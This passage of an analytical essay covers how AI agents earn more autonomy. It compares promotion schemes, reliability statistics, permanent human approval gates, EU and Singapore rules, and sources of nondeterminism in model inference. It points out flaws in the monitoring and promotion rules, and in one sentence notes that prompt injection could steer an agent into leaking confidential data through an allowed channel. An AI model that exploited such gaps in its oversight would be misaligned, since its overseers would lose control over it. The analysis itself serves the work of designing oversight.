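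The essay also proposes finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls short of a chosen threshold, a person gives it a little help and it tries again, with more help each round until it passes. The least help it needs to reach the threshold determines its level. An outside body could then issue an *autonomy certificate* stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the model, prompts, tools or environment.

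This would give a team a maximum level, or perhaps a starting level, but no rule for moving an agent up based on its daily work. Passing without help also shows only that an agent can work alone. The decision to let it do so depends on how much harm a mistake could do, and the essay acknowledges that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

### Four schemes for promotion

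Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, point out that scales of autonomy describe the levels but not how to move between them, and offer a formula for moving. Malik describes promoting the agents on Azure's network, whose safety checks the previous section discussed, to greater autonomy. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives Amazon's cloud customers a scoring system to copy. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose autonomy levels for agents that do office work such as sales.

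| Scheme | Levels, from lowest to highest | What the level covers | Evidence for promotion | Who promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Observe only, sandbox, draft, autonomous | One skill | A falling correction rate below a ceiling, plus a quality score if one exists | A person, once the evidence qualifies |
| Malik | Advisory, supervised, monitored, autonomous, self-improving | One category of incident | Five measures above their thresholds for a minimum period | Software |
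| AWS | Probation, supervised, trusted, autonomous | The whole agent | A weighted score over the last 50 actions | Software |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Shadow, assist, autonomous with spot checks, full | One skill | Left open | A person |

AWS is the only one of the four to give an agent a single level for everything it does, which weakens the link between what the agent has done well and what it is then allowed to do. An agent on probation may only read and list things. If it does so well enough, it may also write, although a person still approves high-risk actions. It therefore gains write access without having written anything. Larsen and Moghaddam avoid this by having an agent at the shadow level draft the action that it would later carry out. In their example, a sales agent assesses potential customers with full autonomy but may only draft its part in a contract negotiation. Weber and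 Taneja's agents likewise draft the same work that they will eventually do alone.

The five measures in Malik's scheme are the share of incidents resolved correctly without a person, the time to resolution, the share of actions that were wrong or unnecessary, how often software had to roll a change back, and how often people overrode the agent. Malik gives no thresholds for them. The first measure is also hard to apply at the lowest level, where people carry out every action, so it is always zero. A team would presumably have to count the suggestions that engineers carried out unchanged instead.

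AWS does publish its weights and thresholds. The score runs from 0 to 100, with accuracy weighted at 25%, efficiency at 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each. The top level covers scores from 91 to 100. An agent must score 96 to enter it, five points above the bottom of the range, and stays there until its score falls back to 91. The gap prevents an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth between levels.

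Averages can hide a serious weakness, so AWS adds a separate minimum for safety, but it doesn't suggest a value. The safety figure takes operators' rejections into account, so if they reject 20% of an agent's proposals, it can't exceed 80. With perfect marks on everything else, the agent would still score 96 overall (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80), just enough for full access. Perfect marks are improbable for such an agent, but a team that copies the weights should choose the safety minimum with this case in mind.

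A window of 50 actions can also pass quickly. An agent that sorts 10,000 support tickets a day, taking one action for each, finishes the window in about seven minutes. AWS advises promoting slowly and requires the score to stay above the threshold for the whole window, but those seven minutes won't include a month-end rush or a holiday weekend. Airlines had to wait a year partly because some conditions occur only once a year. Malik's minimum period would serve the same purpose if a team made it long enough.

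The schemes still rely on deterministic software to enforce each level. AWS blocks write actions with a rule that runs outside the agent, and removes the rule when the agent is promoted. Larsen and Moghaddam record each skill's level in a field that agents can't edit, though agents may revise the instructions in the same file. Ordinary code checks the level before any action goes out. An agent's record changes how much this code lets through, but the code stays in place. Larsen and Moghaddam would also keep a person in charge of legal commitments and large refunds at every level.

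Larsen and Moghaddam let only a person raise a skill's level, and they call the question of how results should otherwise change it "open". For a company's first trial, they suggest tracking how long a skill takes to reach full autonomy, along with the rates of new faults and rollbacks. Measuring the time to full autonomy could tempt a team to promote skills too early, especially if faults tend to appear after the promotion.

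### Working through the Digital Apprentice's formula

In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent starts by watching people work and moves to the sandbox when a person allows it. There it drafts outputs, and a supervisor reviews every one. At the next level its drafts take effect once a person approves them, and at the top level it acts alone under monitoring. The formula governs every promotion after the sandbox.

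It groups an agent's outputs for one skill into windows of N consecutive outputs that don't overlap, and W_t stands for the t-th window. For each output x, c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct it and 0 otherwise. The correction rate for a window is the average:

ρ(W_t) = (1/N) × Σ c(x), summed over the outputs x in W_t

The agent then has to meet these conditions:

- **Improvement (C1).** The correction rate is lower than it was k windows earlier: ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_t−k). Weber and Taneja set k to 3.
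- **Few corrections (C2).** The correction rate is no higher than a ceiling: ρ(W_t) ≤ τ_corr.
- **Quality (Q1).** At least a share p of the outputs in the window reach a quality score of τ. This applies only if the team has a validated way to score quality.
- **Authorization (H_auth).** A person has signed off, which sets H_auth to 1.

In symbols, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

Graduate ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (¬Scorer ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

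The team chooses all of the promotion rule's settings except k. Suppose a team without a quality scorer uses windows of 50 outputs and a ceiling of 8%. The agent needs 10 corrections in its first window, then 7, then 5, then settles at 3.

| Window | Corrections out of 50 | Correction rate | Rate three windows earlier | Ready for sign-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | None | No |
| 2 | 7 | 14% | None | No |
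| 3 | 5 | 10% | None | No |
| 4 | 3 | 6% | 20% | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 6% | 14% | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 6% | 6% | No |

The agent qualifies in the fourth window, after 200 outputs, because 6% is below both the 8% ceiling and the 20% from three windows earlier. A person can then sign. If nobody signs by the end of the sixth window, the agent stops qualifying because its work, though as good as before, is no longer improving.

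Read literally, the formula never promotes an agent that needs no corrections, because its rate is always 0% and so never falls. An agent that needs one correction in its first window and none afterwards qualifies in the fourth window, since 0% is lower than 2%. Weber and Taneja surely didn't intend this, and a team could fix it by requiring only that the rate has not risen (≤ in place of <). Both the error-free agent and the one that had settled at 6% would then qualify.

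Chance also has a large effect on windows this small. Suppose an agent isn't improving at all, and each of its outputs has an independent 6% chance of needing correction. It would still meet both correction conditions in about 40% of windows, because the count happened to be higher three windows earlier. If its true rate were 12%, well above the ceiling, it would meet them in about 22% of windows, and it gets another try after every 50 outputs. Larger windows would reduce these errors but delay every promotion.

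The person who signs is meant to catch such cases, as is the quality scorer, if the team has one. But Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully.

### Evidence from deployments and pilots

Malik reports the most substantial results. After several months of gradual deployment, Azure's agents resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, taking minutes where people had taken hours. The agents made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none of these repairs visibly affected customers.

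These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because Malik doesn't say how many incidents they cover. A record of no harm from 20 unnecessary repairs would be much weaker evidence than the same record from 2,000. The promotion rule also affects the resolution rate. If agents act alone only in categories where they have already done well, a high rate there is partly a result of the selection. Choosing those categories is the rule's purpose, but the rate doesn't show how many categories stayed at the lower levels, or how much work they contained.

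Malik also has no comparison group. The agents had snapshots, rollback and limits on blast radius throughout, so they might have had the same safety record if they had acted alone from the first day. Engineers might also have resolved incidents almost as fast by approving each repair with one click.

Weber and Taneja, who work at the company Pheo, ran a small pilot to test ways of improving the quality of an agent's output. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether they gave a realistic next step. With plain document lookup, the average score was 0.717. Generating several answers and keeping the best raised it to 0.780, and combining different answers raised it to 0.803. After the researchers turned an expert's material into explicit guidance on method and style, the average reached 0.957.

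They then switched to prompts on a new topic, and the average slipped to 0.930. The score for giving a realistic next step fell to 0.770. Changing how the system generated answers brought that score back to 0.905 and the average back to 0.957. A team could use this kind of monitoring to notice that an agent has moved beyond what it does well. But the averages differ by less than 0.03, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The scores also predate any human review. The pilot didn't promote an agent from one level to another, so it provides no evidence on whether the formula picks the right moment to do so.

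GitLab describes a company that introduced AI code review in stages. Its first attempt was noisy and sometimes wrong, and engineers soon stopped trusting it. The company then tried commercial tools with a few teams, found that the tools caught problems people had missed, and extended them to more teams. Later it let an agent attempt to fix each problem before a person looked at it, but a person still made the final check. The staged approach probably limited the damage from the poor first version. But GitLab gives no error rates, and the company never reached the stage of accepting an agent's fixes unchecked.

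None of the four schemes comes with a trial that compares agents promoted on evidence with agents held at a fixed level. AWS presents its scoring system as a design and reports no results from using it, and Larsen and Moghaddam haven't tested theirs. Díaz and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured the effects of the "harness", their term for all the technical and organizational mechanisms teams use to govern agents.

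A company with enough work could run such a trial itself. It could take 60 similar action classes and randomly assign 20 to promotion based on track record, 20 to permanent human approval, and 20 to full autonomy from the start, with the same checks and rollback for all. After six months it would compare the hours engineers spent on review and the cost of the mistakes that got through. Serious failures, such as deleting a production database, are rare, so the trial would probably end before anyone learned which group was more likely to have them. It would mostly measure saved time and small mistakes.

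## The case for fixed limits however good the record

Few teams could ever collect a record long enough to justify giving an agent more autonomy over actions that could destroy a company's customer data, and the same is true of changes to billing records. Supporters of fixed limits conclude that some actions should always require a person's approval, or be unavailable to the agent, even if it has never made a mistake.

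The statistical part of this argument is older than AI agents and comes from work on computers that control airplanes and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish that software is reliable enough for uses where failure could kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion.

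Neither paper argues for human approval, though. That argument would also need the premise that having a person check each action makes harm less likely. This is plausible for deleting a database, since a person can ask whether anybody still uses it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further and opposes full autonomy. How much that would forbid depends on how full autonomy is defined, because even agents at the top of the promotion schemes in the previous section still face deterministic checks.

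### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, a team can ask how high p could be before such a record became implausible. If it draws the line at a 5% chance, the calculation is:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

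Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent runs without a failure. If the true rate were higher, n runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

A post on tianpan.co gives example requirements for promoting an agent. Its error rate on write operations must stay below 0.5% over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer. People must also override it less than 3% of the time, and its behavior must stay close to its usual pattern. However, 500 operations without an error only bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.6%, and it takes 598 to reach 0.5%.

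The bar also allows two errors in 500 operations, a rate of 0.4%. With two errors, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 1.25%, and the team would need about 1,260 operations with no further errors to bring it below 0.5%. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, twice the limit, would make two or fewer errors in 500 operations about 12% of the time. This shortfall in evidence hardly matters when mistakes are minor, but it is much more serious when one error is a disaster.

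### A billion hours and 275 million miles

Littlewood and Strigini report that the most frequently quoted target for civil airplanes is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They defend it as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each with one system at that failure rate, would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years, and each airplane has many critical systems.

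The rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours to support that claim, or about 342,000 years on one computer. Running many copies at once shortens the time, but not enough. Butler and Finelli consider a somewhat stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculate that 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce their first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also show that, under their assumptions, someone with no prior opinion who sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of a further t hours without one at t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand, and only a 1% chance of another 99,000.

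Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that show up often are fixed first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

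Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organization. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, as the rule of three gives (3 / 1.09 × 100 million). *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016) reports that some scenarios required hundreds of billions of miles, and that the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

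By Waymo's own count, its taxis had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. That was less than half of the 275 million, but a record that had looked decades away was now within reach of one large fleet. Whether it is practical to build such a record depends heavily on how often the system does the job.

A system can also be safe even if nobody can prove it in advance. Strigini (2025) points out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, although nobody could prove beforehand that it would meet targets of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) mention American telephone switches that contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable these systems were by running a great many of them. Engineers had also built up some confidence beforehand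 by keeping designs simple and changing as little as possible from one version to the next. Teams that use language models have less basis for such confidence, since a new model may differ from the old one in ways that nobody has listed.

### Why the average is the wrong number to check

Some teams keep a running trust score for an agent instead of waiting for a fixed number of clean runs. Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* describes one that a game developer built with a *Beta distribution*, a curve over all the success rates an agent might have. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape. Each class of action starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. An approval adds 1 to α, and a rejection adds 2 to β because Schachter wants failures to count for more. The average of the curve is α / (α + β).

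Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have an average of 0.9. If every outcome counts as 1, the first describes an agent with eight successes and no failures, and the second describes an agent with 89 successes and nine failures. The second agent's success rate is probably close to 90%, but the first agent's could easily be much lower, because an agent that succeeds only 75% of the time would get eight successes in a row about one time in ten.

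A *lower bound* accounts for this. It is the success rate that the agent has a 95% chance of exceeding, which is 0.72 for Beta(9, 1) and about 0.85 for Beta(90, 10). A gate that requires an average of 0.8 would pass both agents, while one that requires a lower bound of 0.8 would pass only the second. For agents with clean records, this test is almost the same as the rule of three, and the number of runs required differs by one.

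Schachter's gate handles the problem with a separate uncertainty score, equal to 2 / (α + β). An agent may act alone if its average is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty is no more than 0.15. This stops the agent with eight successes, whose uncertainty is 0.2. But an agent can pass after 12 unedited approvals in a row, when its lower bound is only 0.79, which means it might still be wrong about a fifth of the time.

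A second check multiplies the stakes by the chance of failure and by the uncertainty, and sends the action to a person if the result is high. But uncertainty shrinks as the record grows, whatever the record contains. For example, an agent might have handled 10,000 high-stakes actions and got 5% of them wrong. Even with rejections counted double, its average is about 0.9, which passes the first check. Its uncertainty is about 0.0002, so the product is close to zero and the agent may act alone, although knowing its failure rate precisely is no reason to accept the failures. Schachter's stakes also run only from 0.1 to 1, so the worst possible mistake counts for at most ten times as much as the mildest.

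### Letting the stakes set the bar

Supporters of progressive autonomy can reply that the bar should rise with the cost of a mistake, but that none of this requires permanent limits. Suppose a review costs $2 and catches every error. The break-even error rate, which the previous section calculated for other figures, is then $2 divided by the cost of an error. The rule of three gives the number of clean runs needed to show that an agent's error rate is below that level. The last column assumes that the agent does the task 20 times a day.

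| Cost of one error | Break-even error rate | Clean runs needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1% | 300 | 15 days |
| $20,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 4 years |
| $200,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 | 41 years |

The reviews along the way always cost about three times as much as one error, from $600 in the first row to $600,000 in the last. A team that handles 10,000 cases a day would reach the required 300,000 clean runs in a month and could recover that money within another month. But severe actions tend to be rare. A team that deletes ten production databases a month would need 2,500 years to reach 300,000 clean deletions.

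The 95% bound is cautious, and a team could reasonably choose otherwise. A team that only wanted to minimize its expected costs and had no prior opinion of the agent would drop review after about a third as many clean runs. For database deletions, collecting that many runs would still take more than 800 years.

So for rare and severe actions, the two views are nearly the same in practice. They still differ in principle, because a bar that rises with the stakes stays finite as long as someone can put a price on the mistake. Pricing the mistake works for a wrong refund, but it's much less convincing when the mistake would kill someone or close the company, and breaking even on average is little help to a firm that can't survive the loss.

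A fixed limit can also reduce the harm a mistake does. If ordinary code caps an agent's refunds at $200, the worst wrong refund costs $200, and 300 runs without an error may be enough for the team to stop reviewing refunds within the cap. If "delete" moves a database to storage that keeps it for 30 days, the team can undo a wrong deletion with an afternoon's work, if somebody notices it within those 30 days. Some fixed limits therefore make it easier for an agent to earn autonomy within them.

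### Evidence from outside the record

Besides a long clean record, a team may have evidence from testing the agent in a simulated environment, or from an earlier agent that did well on the same work. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the record by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it after each run. But the result can depend heavily on the prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone needs a system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

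In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini and others developed later, the team states only the part of its belief that it can defend. The method fills in the rest in whatever way is least favorable to the claim. Suppose a team wants to claim that an agent's error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Its tests make it 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and it has no view about the other 10%. In the worst case for the claim, a good agent's rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. A bad agent's rate is just over 1 in 1,000, since a bad agent with a higher rate would soon give itself away. After n clean runs, the odds in favor of the claim are then at least:

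(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)^n

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 830 clean runs, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. If the team had been only 50% confident at the start, it would need about 3,270. The method requires a team to state its initial optimism, but it doesn't show whether the 90% was justified. The reduction in runs is also too small to make the method practical for the rarest actions. If both error rates were 100 times lower, the team would need about 83,000 clean runs, which is still about 700 years of database deletions.

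Simulation may do more to weaken the case for permanent limits. An agent that deletes ten real databases a month can rehearse deleting thousands of fake ones overnight. If each rehearsal takes five minutes, 1,000 machines can run 300,000 of them in 25 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 that a system used once a day could meet the aviation target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They warned, however, that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

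Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. The weak point is then the test itself, because the simulation and the program that marks the answers may not be completely trustworthy. For example, a simulated company may not include a database labeled "test" three years ago that the billing system now depends on. If the simulation leaves out that kind of trap, 300,000 rehearsals without a failure are no evidence that the agent would avoid it.

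They also deny having set a numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other authors often credit them with one, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it, and it moves as technology changes. When engineers can't demonstrate that a system meets its requirement, they see the remaining choices as to deploy it with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a less strict requirement and defend it openly as an acceptable risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepts that tests can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but finds that in practice the bound isn't low enough for critical systems such as avionics.

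### When copies fail together

All of these calculations assume that runs fail independently. Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently too. Three teams would each write a version, and the system would use the majority answer, as in Malik's votes among model calls. Butler and Finelli consider a case in which each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. The chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they aren't.

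In the best-known test of this assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another, which Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

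Copies of a single language model are even less likely to fail independently than the 27 programs, which different people wrote, because the copies share the same training. Random sampling makes their outputs vary, but a misconception from training will tend to show up in most of them.

This can make a record look much longer than it is. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each perform one action a day, and on one day in 1,000, on average, something unusual makes them all fail, such as a vendor changing a file format. The error rate is 1 in 1,000, but the team has a 61% chance of seeing no failures in the first 500 days (0.999^500). By then it would have logged 500,000 clean actions, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6 in a million, which is far too low. Counting each day as a single run gives a correct upper bound of 0.6% a day.

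The team might have coped easily with one failure a day, for instance by restoring one customer's data each morning, but on the bad day it gets 1,000 at once. A fixed limit on how many copies may take the same action within an hour would reduce the damage, whether or not anyone had estimated the error rate correctly. Malik's limits on how many devices Azure's agents may affect at once serve the same purpose.

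### Approvals that stay in place

Several designers of progressive schemes accept some permanent gates. Larsen and Moghaddam require a person to approve hiring decisions, legal commitments and large refunds at every level. In the example on tianpan.co, a customer-service agent may approve refunds under $50 on its own but always passes disputes to a person. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) keeps human oversight at its highest stage, "full autonomy with human governance", but that oversight covers policy rather than individual actions. Schachter's system is an exception, because high-stakes actions such as changing a contract can eventually go ahead without approval if the trust score is high enough.

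Where a team places the gate matters as much as whether it is permanent. Larsen and Moghaddam's software checks whether an agent's level is high enough to use a skill, but not the content of the messages it then sends. They acknowledge that prompt injection could lead an agent to send confidential data through a channel it is allowed to use. A permanent gate on legal commitments would not catch a commitment made in an ordinary email unless the email was also checked before it was sent.

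Permanent approval is also better judged by comparing the agent alone with the agent and a reviewer, because an engineer who approves an agent's proposal is a second check rather than a replacement for the agent. A comparison between the agent and people working alone could favour the agent. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk, and the same could be true of some engineering work. If tired engineers restore the wrong backup once in 200 attempts, an agent with 600 clean restores already looks at least as good, and requiring an engineer to decide instead could do harm.

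Governments have also started to ask for human control over agents. In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is guidance rather than law. It advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

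The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Article 14, on human oversight, covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk. An agent that upgrades software libraries would usually fall outside that class, while one that serves as a safety component in running an electricity supply could fall within it. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

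Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The closest it comes is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A company could therefore require fewer approvals as an agent's record improves, but it would still have to ensure that people can step in, even if that record were perfect.

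## Whether randomness or unpredictable failure is the real obstacle

Engineers who ask for deterministic systems may want *repeatability*, which is another word for determinism, or *dependability*, which means that the system does its job correctly, including on inputs nobody has tried yet. Good conventional software often has both, so the two are easy to confuse.

A cryptographic hash function is repeatable but not predictable. It turns a file into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. But changing one letter gives a completely different string, which nobody can predict without running the function. Randomized quicksort, a sorting algorithm, is the reverse. It picks an item at random, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this on each part. The steps differ from run to run, but the list always comes out sorted.

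Few engineers would mind leaving the sorting algorithm unattended. An agent that behaved like the hash function would be much harder to trust, because its success on one request would be no evidence that it could handle a slightly different one. Engineers now know how to make a language model repeatable, so they can work out which of their complaints about agents repeatability would resolve.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

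At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, but the probabilities themselves shift slightly from one run to the next.

The shift comes from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

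Thinking Machines Lab finds that when a model generates text, graphics processors hardly ever add up the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, although this is a common explanation for the changing order. If a graphics processor repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it gets exactly the same answer each time.

The order of the additions changes mainly because of *batch size*, the number of requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, each processor core can do all the adding for its own share of the requests. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

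Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server is deterministic in that the same full set of requests gives the same set of outputs. But each user sees only their own request, so to them the output varies for no visible reason.

The differences are tiny, and the same token usually still ranks first. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

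### Making a model repeatable, and the cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor. A *batch-invariant* kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 numbers into however many equal parts will keep the cores busy, while the batch-invariant version always splits it into pieces of 256, with a shorter piece at the end. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

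The fixed order reduces speed because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. A first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard software.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, reduced the slowdown caused by deterministic inference. Their deterministic mode was 34.35% slower on average over six tests with an eight-billion-parameter model, excluding a third way of running the attention step that was 45% to 55% slower. As of September 2025, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. LMSYS hoped to bring the slowdown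 below 20% and for now recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

SGLang can also make random output repeatable. The user supplies a *seed*, a number from which the software derives all its random choices, and the same request with the same seed then gives the same output, even above temperature zero. A team can therefore benefit from variation and still have repeatable runs. For example, it could run an agent with five different seeds, keep the best attempt, and still replay the other four.

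This kind of repeatability has limits. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different processor or software version may give different numbers, so a run may not replay exactly months later. A team that buys access to a model over the internet depends on the provider to offer new kernels. An agent also reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, and if any of these change, the model's input changes too.

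### Measuring reliability apart from success

Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) reports that New York City's official chatbot gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question in 2024. With repeatable inference and identical wording, it would have given all ten the same answer, but that answer would probably still have been wrong. The city might have found the fault sooner, but a shop owner who followed the wrong advice would have been no better off.

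In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure how agents fail separately from how often they succeed. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
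| Robustness | How much success survives faulty tools, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

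Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, run code and handle files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users set the temperature.

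### Consistent agents can be consistently wrong

An agent's outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome was the same every time. An agent that succeeded or failed like a coin flip would average 0.2 rather than zero, since five flips sometimes agree by chance.

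Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a post on an earlier version of the study, gave scores from 30% to 75%, but the researchers have since changed the formula, so those figures don't apply to the final version. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order.

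Repeatable inference would remove most of this inconsistency, at least on τ-bench, where the researchers control the whole environment, but it would not make the agents any better. An agent that now solves a task in three runs out of five would either always solve it or always fail it, and across many such tasks the success rate would stay at about 60%.

Consistent failures are still easier to manage than random ones. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task. A team can learn which tasks the first agent fails and give those to somebody else, but only if the team can recognize the tasks when they come up again with different wording and details.

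### Rewording the request

To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each task five ways without changing its meaning. They divided each agent's success rate on the rewordings by its rate on the original instructions, and capped the result at 1.

Most of the leading models did almost as well with the rewordings on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading usually leads to the same action. An agent searching the web can start in a different direction and build on the misunderstanding at every later step. Newer models were generally a little less sensitive to wording.

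These scores may also miss some of the problem, because they compare averages. If a rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, its score would still be a perfect 1.

Repeatable inference doesn't ensure that a model handles reworded requests consistently. A repeatable model may always handle "Cancel my subscription" correctly and always get "end my plan" wrong, because they are different inputs. Few people word a request exactly the same way twice, so consistency across wordings matters more in practice than whether identical requests get identical answers.

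Most agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out or returning an error, and with changes in data format. The researchers caution that they tried only a narrow range of such changes.

### Whether agents know when they will fail

Unpredictable mistakes would do less damage if an agent could flag its doubtful answers, because a team could then send those to a person. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task.

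Calibration alone isn't enough to identify which outputs are likely to be wrong. A code review agent that gets 70% of its reviews right and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which reviews to check. A second agent is also right 70% of the time, but reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.79 for the first agent and 0.97 for the second.

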